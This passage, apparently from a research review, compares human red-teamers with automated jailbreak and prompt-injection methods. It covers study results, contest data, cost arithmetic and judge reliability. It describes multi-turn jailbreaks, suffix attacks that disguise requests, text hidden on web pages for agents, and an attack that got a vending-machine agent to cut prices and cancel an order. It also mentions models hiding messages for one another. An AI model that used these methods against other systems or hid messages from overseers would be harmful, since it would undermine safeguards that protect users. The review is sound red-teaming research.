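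People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Reducing the scale to yes or no and leaving out the attacker's rating raised agreement to 0.55. One person's rating is therefore a noisy measure of harm, even though human judgement may be the best standard available.

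The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them asked for harmful code, although the models had learned to program. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a type of role-play attack that appeared nowhere in the crowd workers' data.

### Failures that nobody listed

The best argument for human red-teamers is that they notice things they weren't looking for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. A list of forbidden requests would not have included this behavior, because no one had requested it, and a judge that reads only transcripts could not have detected it. OpenAI built new safeguards and tests in response. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read.

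Specialists can also tell whether a dangerous-looking answer is any good. Ganguli and colleagues said they didn't know whether their crowdworkers could do this for questions about weapons or drugs. OpenAI later had scientists assess the laboratory procedures that its o1 models wrote. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need to know more as models' answers become more sophisticated. Expertise is therefore a stronger argument for using a few well-chosen testers than for using a large crowd.

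People are also good at conversation. They can work towards the last scene of *The Glass Harbour* over several messages, none of which has to look like a request for a spoiler. Most of the search algorithms and generators described so far send only a single message.

### Thirty minutes per attacker

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, measured how well human attackers could get past language models' defenses in multi-turn conversations. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release.

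The test used 240 HarmBench requests against four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. The first attacker had 30 minutes to get an answer. If the answer was only partial, a second attacker started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every attack that the attacker rated a full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried, and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, GPT-4o filtered out between 6% and 12% of the attacks that the reviewers had approved.

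The team compared these results with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, each of which sent a single message.

| Defence | How it works | People | Best automated attack | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | Trains the model against attacks on its internal activity | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
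| CYGNET | A closed commercial system related to RR | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract says that human red-teamers achieved success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. This fits LAT and CYGNET well. However, people stayed well below 70% on RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attack, since at least one automated attack worked on more than two-thirds of the requests. CYGNET's 0% rates under automated attack come from its developers' own paper, and those tests may have used different system prompts from the human tests.

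Automated attacks also put the defences in a misleading order. They made CYGNET look safer than RR, but people broke CYGNET more often.

A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The team released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, about five per conversation. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes, but the researchers withheld many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

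In a separate test, Li and colleagues attacked a model from which they had tried to erase hazardous biological knowledge. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and made little progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. People still succeeded 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined, but less often than they had against any of the HarmBench defences. The researchers suspect specialists would have done better.

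The attackers' comments described problems that success rates don't measure. RR tended to produce gibberish in response to certain trigger words, and one attacker said that even a question about what doctors do could cause this. Another wrote that they wouldn't want to use any of these models because all of them were too cautious.

### People or turns?

Li and colleagues warn against using the table to rank people against machines, and say the results are not "a declaration that human red teaming is superior". Human red-teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the algorithms. People had a time limit, whereas the algorithms had a limit on steps or computing. Some of the algorithms could see the target's weights, which the people could not, but people could adjust how random the model's replies were.

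The largest difference is that people had a whole conversation and the algorithms had one message, so the experiment changed both the kind of attacker and the number of turns. Separating the two effects would require limiting people to one message or giving the algorithms several. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn, but people chose how many turns to use, and some of those attacks might have fitted into one message. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated attack that steers a conversation step by step, because its code was not yet public.

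Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, have since compared Crescendo with four other automated multi-turn attacks. They first gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they allowed only ten exchanges, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. Finally, they kept the tighter limits and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for the ordinary Llama-3-8B on 159 HarmBench requests:

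| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| XTeaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 39.0% |
| CoA | 83.7% | 62.9% | 34.6% |
| FITD | 93.1% | 88.7% | 22.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

Automated attacks can use conversations too. Some depend heavily on retries. The success rates of XTeaming and ActorBreaker fell by about 30 percentage points when the attacks could no longer start over. Crescendo's barely fell, so retries alone don't explain its results. Crescendo writes each message in response to the target's last reply, and Zhang and colleagues found that how an attack wrote its messages mattered more than its rules for retrying.

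XTeaming plans a set of different strategies in advance, while Crescendo uses one strategy with some randomness in the wording. When the researchers ran both repeatedly with the same retry rules, the two methods had similar success rates. Automated attacks that retry one good strategy may therefore achieve some of what human red-teamers achieve through creativity.

Part of the human advantage in Li and colleagues' study probably came from multiple turns and retries, but it is hard to say how much. The 2026 tests used the ordinary Llama-3-8B, while Li and colleagues used defences built to be harder to break. Neither study tested automated multi-turn attacks against those defences.

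### One message and many on recent models

Testing a model with only single messages can give badly wrong results, whether the attacker is a person or a program. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations of several messages. They did the work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The table shows attack success rates for six of the models.

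| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 was about nine times as vulnerable in the multi-turn test, though it looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 when tested only with single messages. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it.

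All three Nova models in the study resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test than in the single-message test. This is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone should never make a model harder to break. The explanation must lie partly in the tests, which used different attacks. The single-message set included many prompts that Conley and Chang's colleagues had chosen because they tended to work. The multi-turn rate also counts individual attacks, about five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. The gaps show that the two kinds of test can rank models differently, but they don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

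### What manual testing costs

*M2S* (2025), a paper on turning multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, calls multi-turn jailbreaks by humans time-consuming and expensive at scale. In Li and colleagues' study, the successful jailbreaks took about 170 hours in total, estimated by multiplying the number of successes on each defence by their average length. That excludes failed attempts and reviews. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organizations may not be able to afford the kind of testing OpenAI does.

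The results also vary with the attackers' skill. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were far better at attacking than others, and Li and colleagues used a changing group of attackers whose skill varied. If a developer repeats a manual test on next month's model and fewer attacks succeed, they can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the testers have got worse. Reusing the old prompts solves that problem, but only tests whether the model resists attacks its makers already know about.

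Human red-teamers can write enough attacks for some kinds of training, though critics also say they write too few. Hundreds of people wrote 39,000 attacks for Anthropic, enough to train a model that scores harmlessness, which Anthropic then used to make its chatbots safer. But Perez and colleagues' untrained generator wrote half a million questions. In July 2026 OpenAI said it built GPT-Red partly because existing approaches to red-teaming did not scale and had become a bottleneck.

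Red-teaming is also hard on the testers, who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful text. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving them mental health support and fair pay. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers said they enjoyed the task, though they could choose topics they were comfortable with.

### Contests

Offering prizes is one way to get more human attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which anyone can try to break leading models. Its first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models (Gray Swan, 2024).

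The contest in March and April 2025 was far larger, with 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). The targets were AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions, and contestants tried to make them misbehave in 44 specified ways. An automatic judge scored the attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviewed appeals by hand. The success rate per conversation ranged from 1.5% to 6.5%, but contestants broke every model many times. The top five contestants tied at 924 distinct breaks each, which would match each of them producing all 44 behaviours on 21 of the models.

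The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 for each success. The cost was low partly because thousands of people took part but only 161 won money. The companies that sponsored the contest received all the attacks, which they could use to test their next models.

Many of the attacks were prompt injections, so not all the results apply to jailbreaks. In a later contest limited to injections, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by a US government centre that helped analyse the data, argues that contests are useful because real attackers keep changing their methods, while fixed tests stay the same. It also reports that attacks on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company buying attacks may therefore get more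 value from one that breaks a strong model than from several that break weak ones.

By late 2026 Gray Swan had run 19 contests and gathered 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from the contests in repeatable tests, which partly answers the complaint that manual red-teaming is hard to repeat. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In the November 2026 results for chemical-weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of jailbreaking Gemini 4 Neon.

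Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026 and offered $300,000, its largest prize fund so far, for prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new site has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates, and a way for the best performers to join real testing projects. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, where vetted participants sometimes attack models without safeguards.

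The beginners' material has a practical purpose. In 2024 a clever tester could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the tester may have to hide text on a web page and set up the environment where the agent will find it. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The site's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

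## Time and success compared: people, search and generators

In Li and colleagues' study, people took between 13 and 17 minutes on average to find a successful jailbreak. Paulus and colleagues timed two per-prompt search methods, GCG at 20.6 minutes per suffix and AutoDAN at 22.9 minutes, averaged over their six target models. Once trained, AdvPrompter generated a suffix in one or two seconds.

These times cover different work. The human time runs until the attacker gets an answer, but leaves out failed attempts. The search time runs until the program has a suffix, which may not work. AdvPrompter's time covers only writing the suffix, so the tester must still wait for the target to reply and for a judge to score the reply. Those steps may well take longer than the writing.

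### Where the 800-fold figure comes from

The 2024 claim that AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier methods is consistent with a comparison to AutoDAN, which takes 22.9 minutes (1,374 seconds). A generator that takes about 1.7 seconds would be 800 times faster. But Paulus and colleagues give AdvPrompter's time only as a range, and the multiple would be 1,374 at one second per suffix and 687 at two.

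Elsewhere, the AdvPrompter paper credits the 800-fold speedup to the search that AdvPrompter runs during training, which tests far fewer candidates than AutoDAN does. The figure seems more likely to describe the finished generator. If each search took 1.7 seconds, the 3,120 searches in a training run would take about an hour and a half, yet training took more than 16 hours, and the only other main step was making small updates to the weights.

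Paulus and colleagues say that two earlier attacks, ICA and Rainbow Teaming, are as fast as AdvPrompter, though neither adapts its prompts to the request.

### Adding the cost of training

Training took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes for targets with 7 billion weights, and 20 hours and 4 minutes for targets with 13 billion. Both figures are for two A100s, which are Nvidia processors built for AI. If $T$ is the training time, $s$ the time for one search and $g$ the time the generator needs for one suffix, the generator has made up for its training after

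$$n = \frac{T}{s - g}$$

suffixes. With $T$ = 972 minutes, $s$ = 20.6 minutes and $g$ = 0.03 minutes, $n$ is about 47. A developer who needs fewer suffixes than that would finish sooner with GCG. For a target with 13 billion weights, the break-even point is about 59.

Someone who tries ten suffixes for each request reaches the break-even point of about 47 after five requests, if the search also needs ten attempts per request. On Vicuna-7b, a single GCG search succeeded more often than ten AdvPrompter suffixes did, so one search per request would be enough and the break-even point would be about 47 requests. Extra attempts are more useful on Llama-2-7b-chat, where a single GCG search usually failed.

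The break-even point also depends on the hardware. Paulus and colleagues name the processors they used for training but don't list any with the search times. The calculation holds if each search also used two A100s, but if each used only one, the training time should count double and the break-even point rises to about 94 suffixes. The search times are also averages over all six targets, two of which have 12 or 13 billion weights. Searches against the smaller models were probably quicker than average, which would raise the break-even point further.

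Search algorithms have improved since then. A search seven times as fast as GCG would take about three minutes, and a generator would have to write about 330 suffixes to match it on total time. Generators have improved too, and Basani and Zhang report shorter training and faster generation for GASP.

### Universal suffixes cost nothing to reuse

Paulus and colleagues needed 5.6 hours to find a universal suffix with GCG and 6.0 hours with AutoDAN. Once a tester has a universal suffix, adding it to another request takes no time, so it would be misleading to divide six hours by AdvPrompter's 1.7 seconds and conclude that AdvPrompter is more than 12,000 times faster.

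Suppose a developer wants to try ten suffixes on each of 104 requests, the size of AdvPrompter's test set. These are the times for finding or writing the suffixes, assuming the same hardware throughout:

| Method | Work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, separate searches | 1,040 searches of 22.9 minutes | 397 hours |
| GCG, separate searches | 1,040 searches of 20.6 minutes | 357 hours |
| AutoDAN, universal suffixes | 10 searches of 6.0 hours | 60 hours |
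| GCG, universal suffixes | 10 searches of 5.6 hours | 56 hours |
| AdvPrompter | 16.2 hours of training, then 1,040 suffixes | 17 hours |

AdvPrompter is still the fastest, but only by a factor of 21 over separate GCG searches and a little over three over universal suffixes. If the developer wanted only one attempt per request, a universal suffix would be much faster, since it takes 5.6 hours and AdvPrompter's training takes 16.2. It would also work about as often on some targets, including Vicuna-7b. The 800-fold difference applies only when AdvPrompter is compared with running a new search for every prompt.

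A company can also block a single universal suffix as soon as someone reports it, and the suffix gives only one attack to a developer who wants thousands of different ones for safety training.

### A new generator for each target

AdvPrompter learns what works on a particular target, so a developer may have to train it again for the next model. Suppose a company tests five versions of its film chatbot, each with 30 questions about film endings. Separate GCG searches would take about 52 hours, while training five generators would take 81. With 300 questions for each version, the searches would take 515 hours and the generators about 82.

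The company could save time by reusing the first generator, since AdvPrompter's suffixes transferred to other models to some extent. It could also continue training that generator instead of starting again. But if the reused generator fails to jailbreak the new chatbot, the company won't know whether the chatbot is safer or the generator is out of date. It will need to retrain the generator or run some searches to find out.

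The training times also exclude preparation. AdvPrompter needed a warm start against Llama-2, which required an extra round of searches on another model and more fine-tuning. Someone has to write the code, choose the settings and repeat any runs that fail. GCG needs some of this work too, but no training set.

### People with scripts and people without

People can also speed up their own attacks by writing a program to send the prompts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) compared people who did this with people who typed everything by hand, using data from Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells tools for automated red-teaming.

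Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In many of the challenges, a chatbot guards a secret string of characters that the user has to extract. In others, the user tries to reach a hidden database table, get the chatbot to write a particular phrase, or make it run a forbidden command. Most of these attacks are prompt injections, not jailbreaks. Many of the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, an open model from 2023.

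Mulla and colleagues counted all of one user's attempts at one challenge as a single case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used automation and 47.6% of those in which they didn't. They used automation in 347 of roughly 6,600 cases, or 5.2%. The abstract wrongly describes this figure as a share of users, and the introduction wrongly describes it as a share of attacks.

In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same person also attacked by hand, and in the other 160, a person presumably still chose what the program should try. The study therefore compares people who used code with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about GCG or trained generators. In one example, a user's program sent 614 variations on a database query, the last of which revealed the secret. In another, a person working by hand got a chatbot's secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into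 a riddle.

### Why the scripts may look better than they are

The users chose whether to automate. Those who did could presumably program, and they cared enough about the challenge to write the code, so they might also have done better than average by hand.

The labelling made this problem worse. Mulla and colleagues first labelled a session manual if it had ten prompts or fewer, and automated if it had over 1,000 prompts or more than 40 within a minute. They then used a classifier and two language models to label the less obvious sessions. A visitor who sent five prompts out of curiosity and never came back would count as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since half the users sent no more than 18 prompts in total and 41% never solved anything.

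Automated attackers also clearly made many more attempts than manual ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because the published averages, 472.5 prompts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one, imply more than twice the total number of attempts in the study. Since only about 2% of all prompts succeeded, some of the automated attackers' advantage may come from making more attempts, which is easy for a program. That benefits a developer, but it doesn't show that the programs wrote better prompts.

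The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. If manual attackers had faced the same mix of challenges as automated ones, with the same success rate on each as before, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Automation also succeeded more often on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on several of them, only a handful of people used it.

The typical successful automated attack took 11.6 minutes, about five times as long as the typical successful manual one. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased, because someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program. The manual times therefore come disproportionately from challenges that were easy to solve.

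The times for individual challenges are even less reliable. Time was measured from a user's first prompt to the successful one, including breaks, so one person who returned after a month could greatly change an average. The researchers give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for one of the database challenges, but their table shows that nobody solved it purely by hand.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of the ideas and programs try out the variations. The advice is sensible, but their results support it only weakly. People who mixed the two approaches solved 63.1% of their cases, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. Perhaps many in the mixed group turned to code after failing by hand, which would mean that their cases were harder to begin with.

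### GPT-Red against human contestants

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger advantage for a trained attacker, GPT-Red. It succeeded in 84% of prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios.

The human attacks came from the contest that CAISI helped to analyse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios against agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. If spread evenly, the attempts would come to about 510 per scenario for each of the 13 models.

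OpenAI built its own copy of the contest's scenarios, took out the human-written attacks and had its models write new ones. The human contestants had finished months earlier, so they couldn't respond to anything that happened in the test.

It isn't obvious what the 13% measures, but the likeliest reading is that 13% of the human-written attacks in OpenAI's dataset worked on GPT-5.1. OpenAI's technical paper describes a dataset of scenarios that come with such attacks, and compares average success rates. The 13% can't be the share of all contest attempts that worked, because Dziemian and colleagues found that only 8.5% of attempts succeeded against even the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it were the share of the 41 scenarios in which anyone succeeded, the contestants would have broken GPT-5.1 in only about five of them, which seems low for thousands of attempts.

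On that reading, the test compared single attacks by people with attacks that GPT-Red had already tried on the target and revised. GPT-Red can also see the target's token probabilities and judge models' verdicts through OpenAI's testing tool. The contestants also had many attempts, but a score based on individual attacks gives them no credit for eventually finding one that worked.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, the model from which it trained GPT-Red, also support this. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without testing them on the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could send trial attacks, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of trials. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from access to the target and part from training.

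GPT-Red may also have practiced against GPT-5.1 or similar models, because OpenAI trained it against a range of earlier OpenAI models, though the company says the scenarios and goals differed from those in training. The contestants had 13 models to attack, from several companies.

OpenAI says that training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models, which must be far more than AdvPrompter's 16 hours on two processors. OpenAI gives no figure in money or hours, and there is no record of how long the contestants spent on the scenarios in the comparison, so nobody can calculate a break-even point like AdvPrompter's.

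OpenAI's own copy of the contest still shows that GPT-Red finds working attacks in most of a set of scenarios that OpenAI didn't design for its training. In a separate test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. No human team tried the same task, so the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people.

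OpenAI says the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, human testers keep catching things that GPT-Red misses, and it is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images. It has also had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections. The 84% is therefore poor evidence of how it would compare with people at jailbreaking a chatbot.

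### Why the studies disagree

People did better than automated attacks in some comparisons. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a large group of people collectively broke defences more reliably than an automated search. Li and colleagues' testers also beat the automated attacks they were compared with.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes. Suppose 100 people each make one attempt to get the ending of *The Glass Harbour*, and each has an independent 5% chance. Their average success rate is 5%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. A generator that gets the ending 60% of the time would score twelve times as high as the people on the first measure and clearly lower on the second. A developer can use the average to estimate how often one ordinary attacker will succeed,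 but the group's result better predicts what will happen when the chatbot is open to the public.

The attackers also varied widely, so a result about one kind doesn't carry over to the others. Crucible's users included beginners who left after a few prompts, while Li and colleagues used experienced testers. The automated attackers ranged from a short program written by a hobbyist to a model that OpenAI trained at enormous expense.

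The tasks also differed. A program can check instantly whether it has extracted a secret string, so it can try hundreds of variations without anyone reading the replies. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is harder for a program to recognize, so making many attempts is less useful. People have an advantage when an attack takes a long conversation, at least over programs that send only one message.

Li and colleagues' automated attacks date from 2023 and 2024, before GPT-Red existed, and most of the Crucible attacks were on models that were already old. The later result is more favourable to trained attackers, as we would expect if they were improving faster than people, but too much else changed between the studies to establish a trend.

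### A comparison with equal budgets

A better test would give people, search and generators the same budget and count how many requests each could get the model to answer. Money is a fairer unit than time, because an hour of a biologist's work costs far more than an hour of processor time.

At invented prices of $60 an hour for a tester and $2 an hour for an A100, a 15-minute manual attempt costs $15, a GCG search costs about 70 cents if it uses one processor, and training AdvPrompter costs about $65. The difference between 47 and 94 searches hardly matters at these prices. If an engineer on the same pay needs a week to get the training to work, that adds $2,400. The published times don't include this work, which may be the largest cost of a small generator.

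The test would need to use the same target for everyone and requests that none of the attackers had seen or trained on. People and programs should also have the same access. If the generator can read the target's probabilities, people should have a tool that displays those probabilities, and if people can hold a conversation with the target, programs should be able to do so too. The organizers could assign testers at random to work by hand or with a program, which would remove the main weakness of the Crucible study. A third group could use a trained generator and edit its prompts.

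The results should show success at every level of effort, because the ranking of the methods may change as effort increases. OpenAI did something similar when it compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten attempts to steal data from a coding agent. It ran each attacker three times and plotted successes against the number of tokens used. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. If the test had allowed only a small number of tokens, it would have shown almost no difference between them.

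People might also be ahead after $500 of spending, when the engineer is still setting up the generator, and behind after $50,000. The organizers would then need to repeat the test on the chatbot's next version and include any retraining in the generator's cost, since a developer would have to pay for that too.

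## Whether the measured successes are real

Paulus and colleagues measured AdvPrompter's main success rates by searching each reply for stock refusal phrases and counting a success if they found none. They gave one example of this method missing a success and one of it counting a false success. In the first, the model began "I'm sorry" and explained that it couldn't build apps, but then gave the harmful instructions anyway. The search counted this as a failure. In the second, the suffix changed a request about how to bully people online into one about how to recognize bullying. The model gave advice on preventing bullying, and the search counted this as a success.

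### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

Counting useless replies as successes can make an ineffective attack look excellent. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly got past GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the replies they got were vacuous or incoherent.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into four languages that models handle poorly, sent them to three small open models, and translated the replies back into English. The success rate was 96.0% when scored with a keyword list, but 2.7% when scored by a language model that graded how useful the replies were. The researchers also read a set of 50 replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request without answering it.

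### How StrongREJECT grades a reply

StrongREJECT is the judge that Souly and colleagues designed to catch such cases. A language model reads the original request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

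where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot describes the last scene of *The Glass Harbour* in some detail but muddles the characters, it might get 4 for specific and 3 for convincing. These become 0.75 and 0.5, for a score of 0.625. "Sure! You'll have to watch it" would get the lowest rating on both and score 0, the same as a refusal.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating as correct. They then compared the scores from StrongREJECT and several older judges with the human ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive bias means that a judge overstated success.

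| Judge | Bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 with a general harmfulness scale | 0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 |

The keyword list also ranked the attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks it rated highest tended to be the ones people rated lowest.

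Souly and colleagues found a reason for this. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model its makers had trained not to refuse, so any change in its answers had to be a change in quality rather than willingness. The jailbreaks that did most to stop ordinary models refusing also tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions fell in the same way when the researchers rewrote the questions as jailbreaks. Checking answers against a keyword list detects the drop in refusals but not the drop in quality.

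StrongREJECT has weaknesses too. Its rubric measures whether a reply is specific and convincing, not whether it is true, so a chatbot that invented a detailed ending might score well. Its accuracy also depends on which model applies the rubric, and papers that report StrongREJECT scores may have used different ones. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (*Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, 2026) applied the rubric with three much smaller models to human-labelled replies from the same project and found average errors between 0.24 and 0.39.

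### AdvPrompter's scores under the stricter judge

Paulus and colleagues knew about these problems in April 2024. They used GPT-4 with the StrongREJECT rubric to rescore the results for two of their six target models. The table compares the two judges' scores for ten attempts and for one.

| Target and attempts | Judge | AdvPrompter | Universal AutoDAN | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, ten | Keywords | 87.5 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
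| Vicuna-7b, ten | StrongREJECT | 72.8 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna-7b, one | Keywords | 33.4 | 63.2 | 36.7 |
| Vicuna-7b, one | StrongREJECT | 22.7 | 51.7 | 46.0 |
| Mistral-7b, ten | Keywords | 96.1 | 86.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7b, ten | StrongREJECT | 85.5 | 71.3 | 89.3 |
| Mistral-7b, one | Keywords | 54.3 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-7b, one | StrongREJECT | 35.1 | 23.4 | 41.4 |

Paulus and colleagues wrote that StrongREJECT lowered the results of every method by 10–15% and left their order unchanged. The order did stay the same at ten attempts, but with one attempt on Mistral-7b, GCG moved from last place to first, displacing AdvPrompter. GCG's single-attempt result on Vicuna-7b rose instead of falling, from 36.7 to 46.0, perhaps because the keyword list had rejected many replies that apologized and then answered.

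The two kinds of figure also measure different things. The keyword figures are the percentage of requests counted as successes, while the StrongREJECT figures average the best score each request got in its one or ten attempts, written as a percentage. An average of 72.8 could mean that 72.8% of the requests got a perfect score and the rest got zero, or that every request got a fairly high score. So the fall from 87.5 to 72.8 doesn't mean that 14.7% of the requests were false successes.

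With only 104 test requests, small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. On Vicuna-7b at ten attempts, the three methods are within four points of one another, or about four requests. GCG's new lead on Mistral-7b is 6.3 points, which contradicts the statement that the order stayed the same but is too small to establish that GCG produces better suffixes.

### When the suffix changes the question

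Di and colleagues, who built ProAdvPrompter, made two criticisms of AdvPrompter. The first is that it often succeeds by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. Suppose the request is "Tell me how *The Glass Harbour* ends", and the generator adds "up on so many lists with *Eleven Keys*, and who directed *Eleven Keys*". The chatbot names the director of *Eleven Keys*, a different film. The keyword list counts this as a success because the chatbot hasn't refused, even though it hasn't said how *The Glass Harbour* ends.

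AdvPrompter's training encourages this, because making the question innocent is an easy way to get a chatbot to start with "Sure".

Di and colleagues showed two such cases, one on Vicuna and one on Llama-3, but didn't count how many of AdvPrompter's successes were like this. They attributed AdvPrompter's lower scores under StrongREJECT to this problem. That can only be part of the explanation, because the scores for GCG's and AutoDAN's universal suffixes fell about as much at ten attempts. On Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter's score fell by 14.7 points, GCG's by 13.7 and AutoDAN's by 13.2.

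Paulus and colleagues had already acknowledged that a suffix can change the request. This happened in their bullying example, which they gave as a reason for using a second judge. Yet their abstract says that the suffixes "veil the input instruction without changing its meaning". That was the aim of the training, but the suffixes did not always achieve it.

### Targets that almost anything can break

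The second criticism is about the choice of targets. Di and colleagues took the handwritten template that they later built into ProAdvPrompter and tested it without any trained suffix. It succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna-7b, 99% to Vicuna-13b and 100% to Mistral-7b. AdvPrompter did worse on all three, even with ten attempts.

If reusing one fixed template succeeds on nearly every request, a high score on these models is poor evidence that a generator has learned anything difficult, because good and mediocre attacks will both score near the top. The template succeeded only about 1% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B, so scores on those models are much better for distinguishing between attacks.

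This comparison is flawed because Di and colleagues also used a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. The template tells the model what kind of reply to give, and some of those replies may have had no substance. A stricter judge would probably lower the 100% success rate, though it is hard to say by how much.

### What ten attempts hide

With ten attempts instead of one, AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna-7b rose from 33.4% to 87.5%, short of the 98% that equal and independent chances would give. About 13 of the 104 requests resisted all ten attempts, instead of about two. If the chance of success on request $i$ is $p_i$, and attempts on the same request are independent, the expected rate over $n$ requests is

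$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

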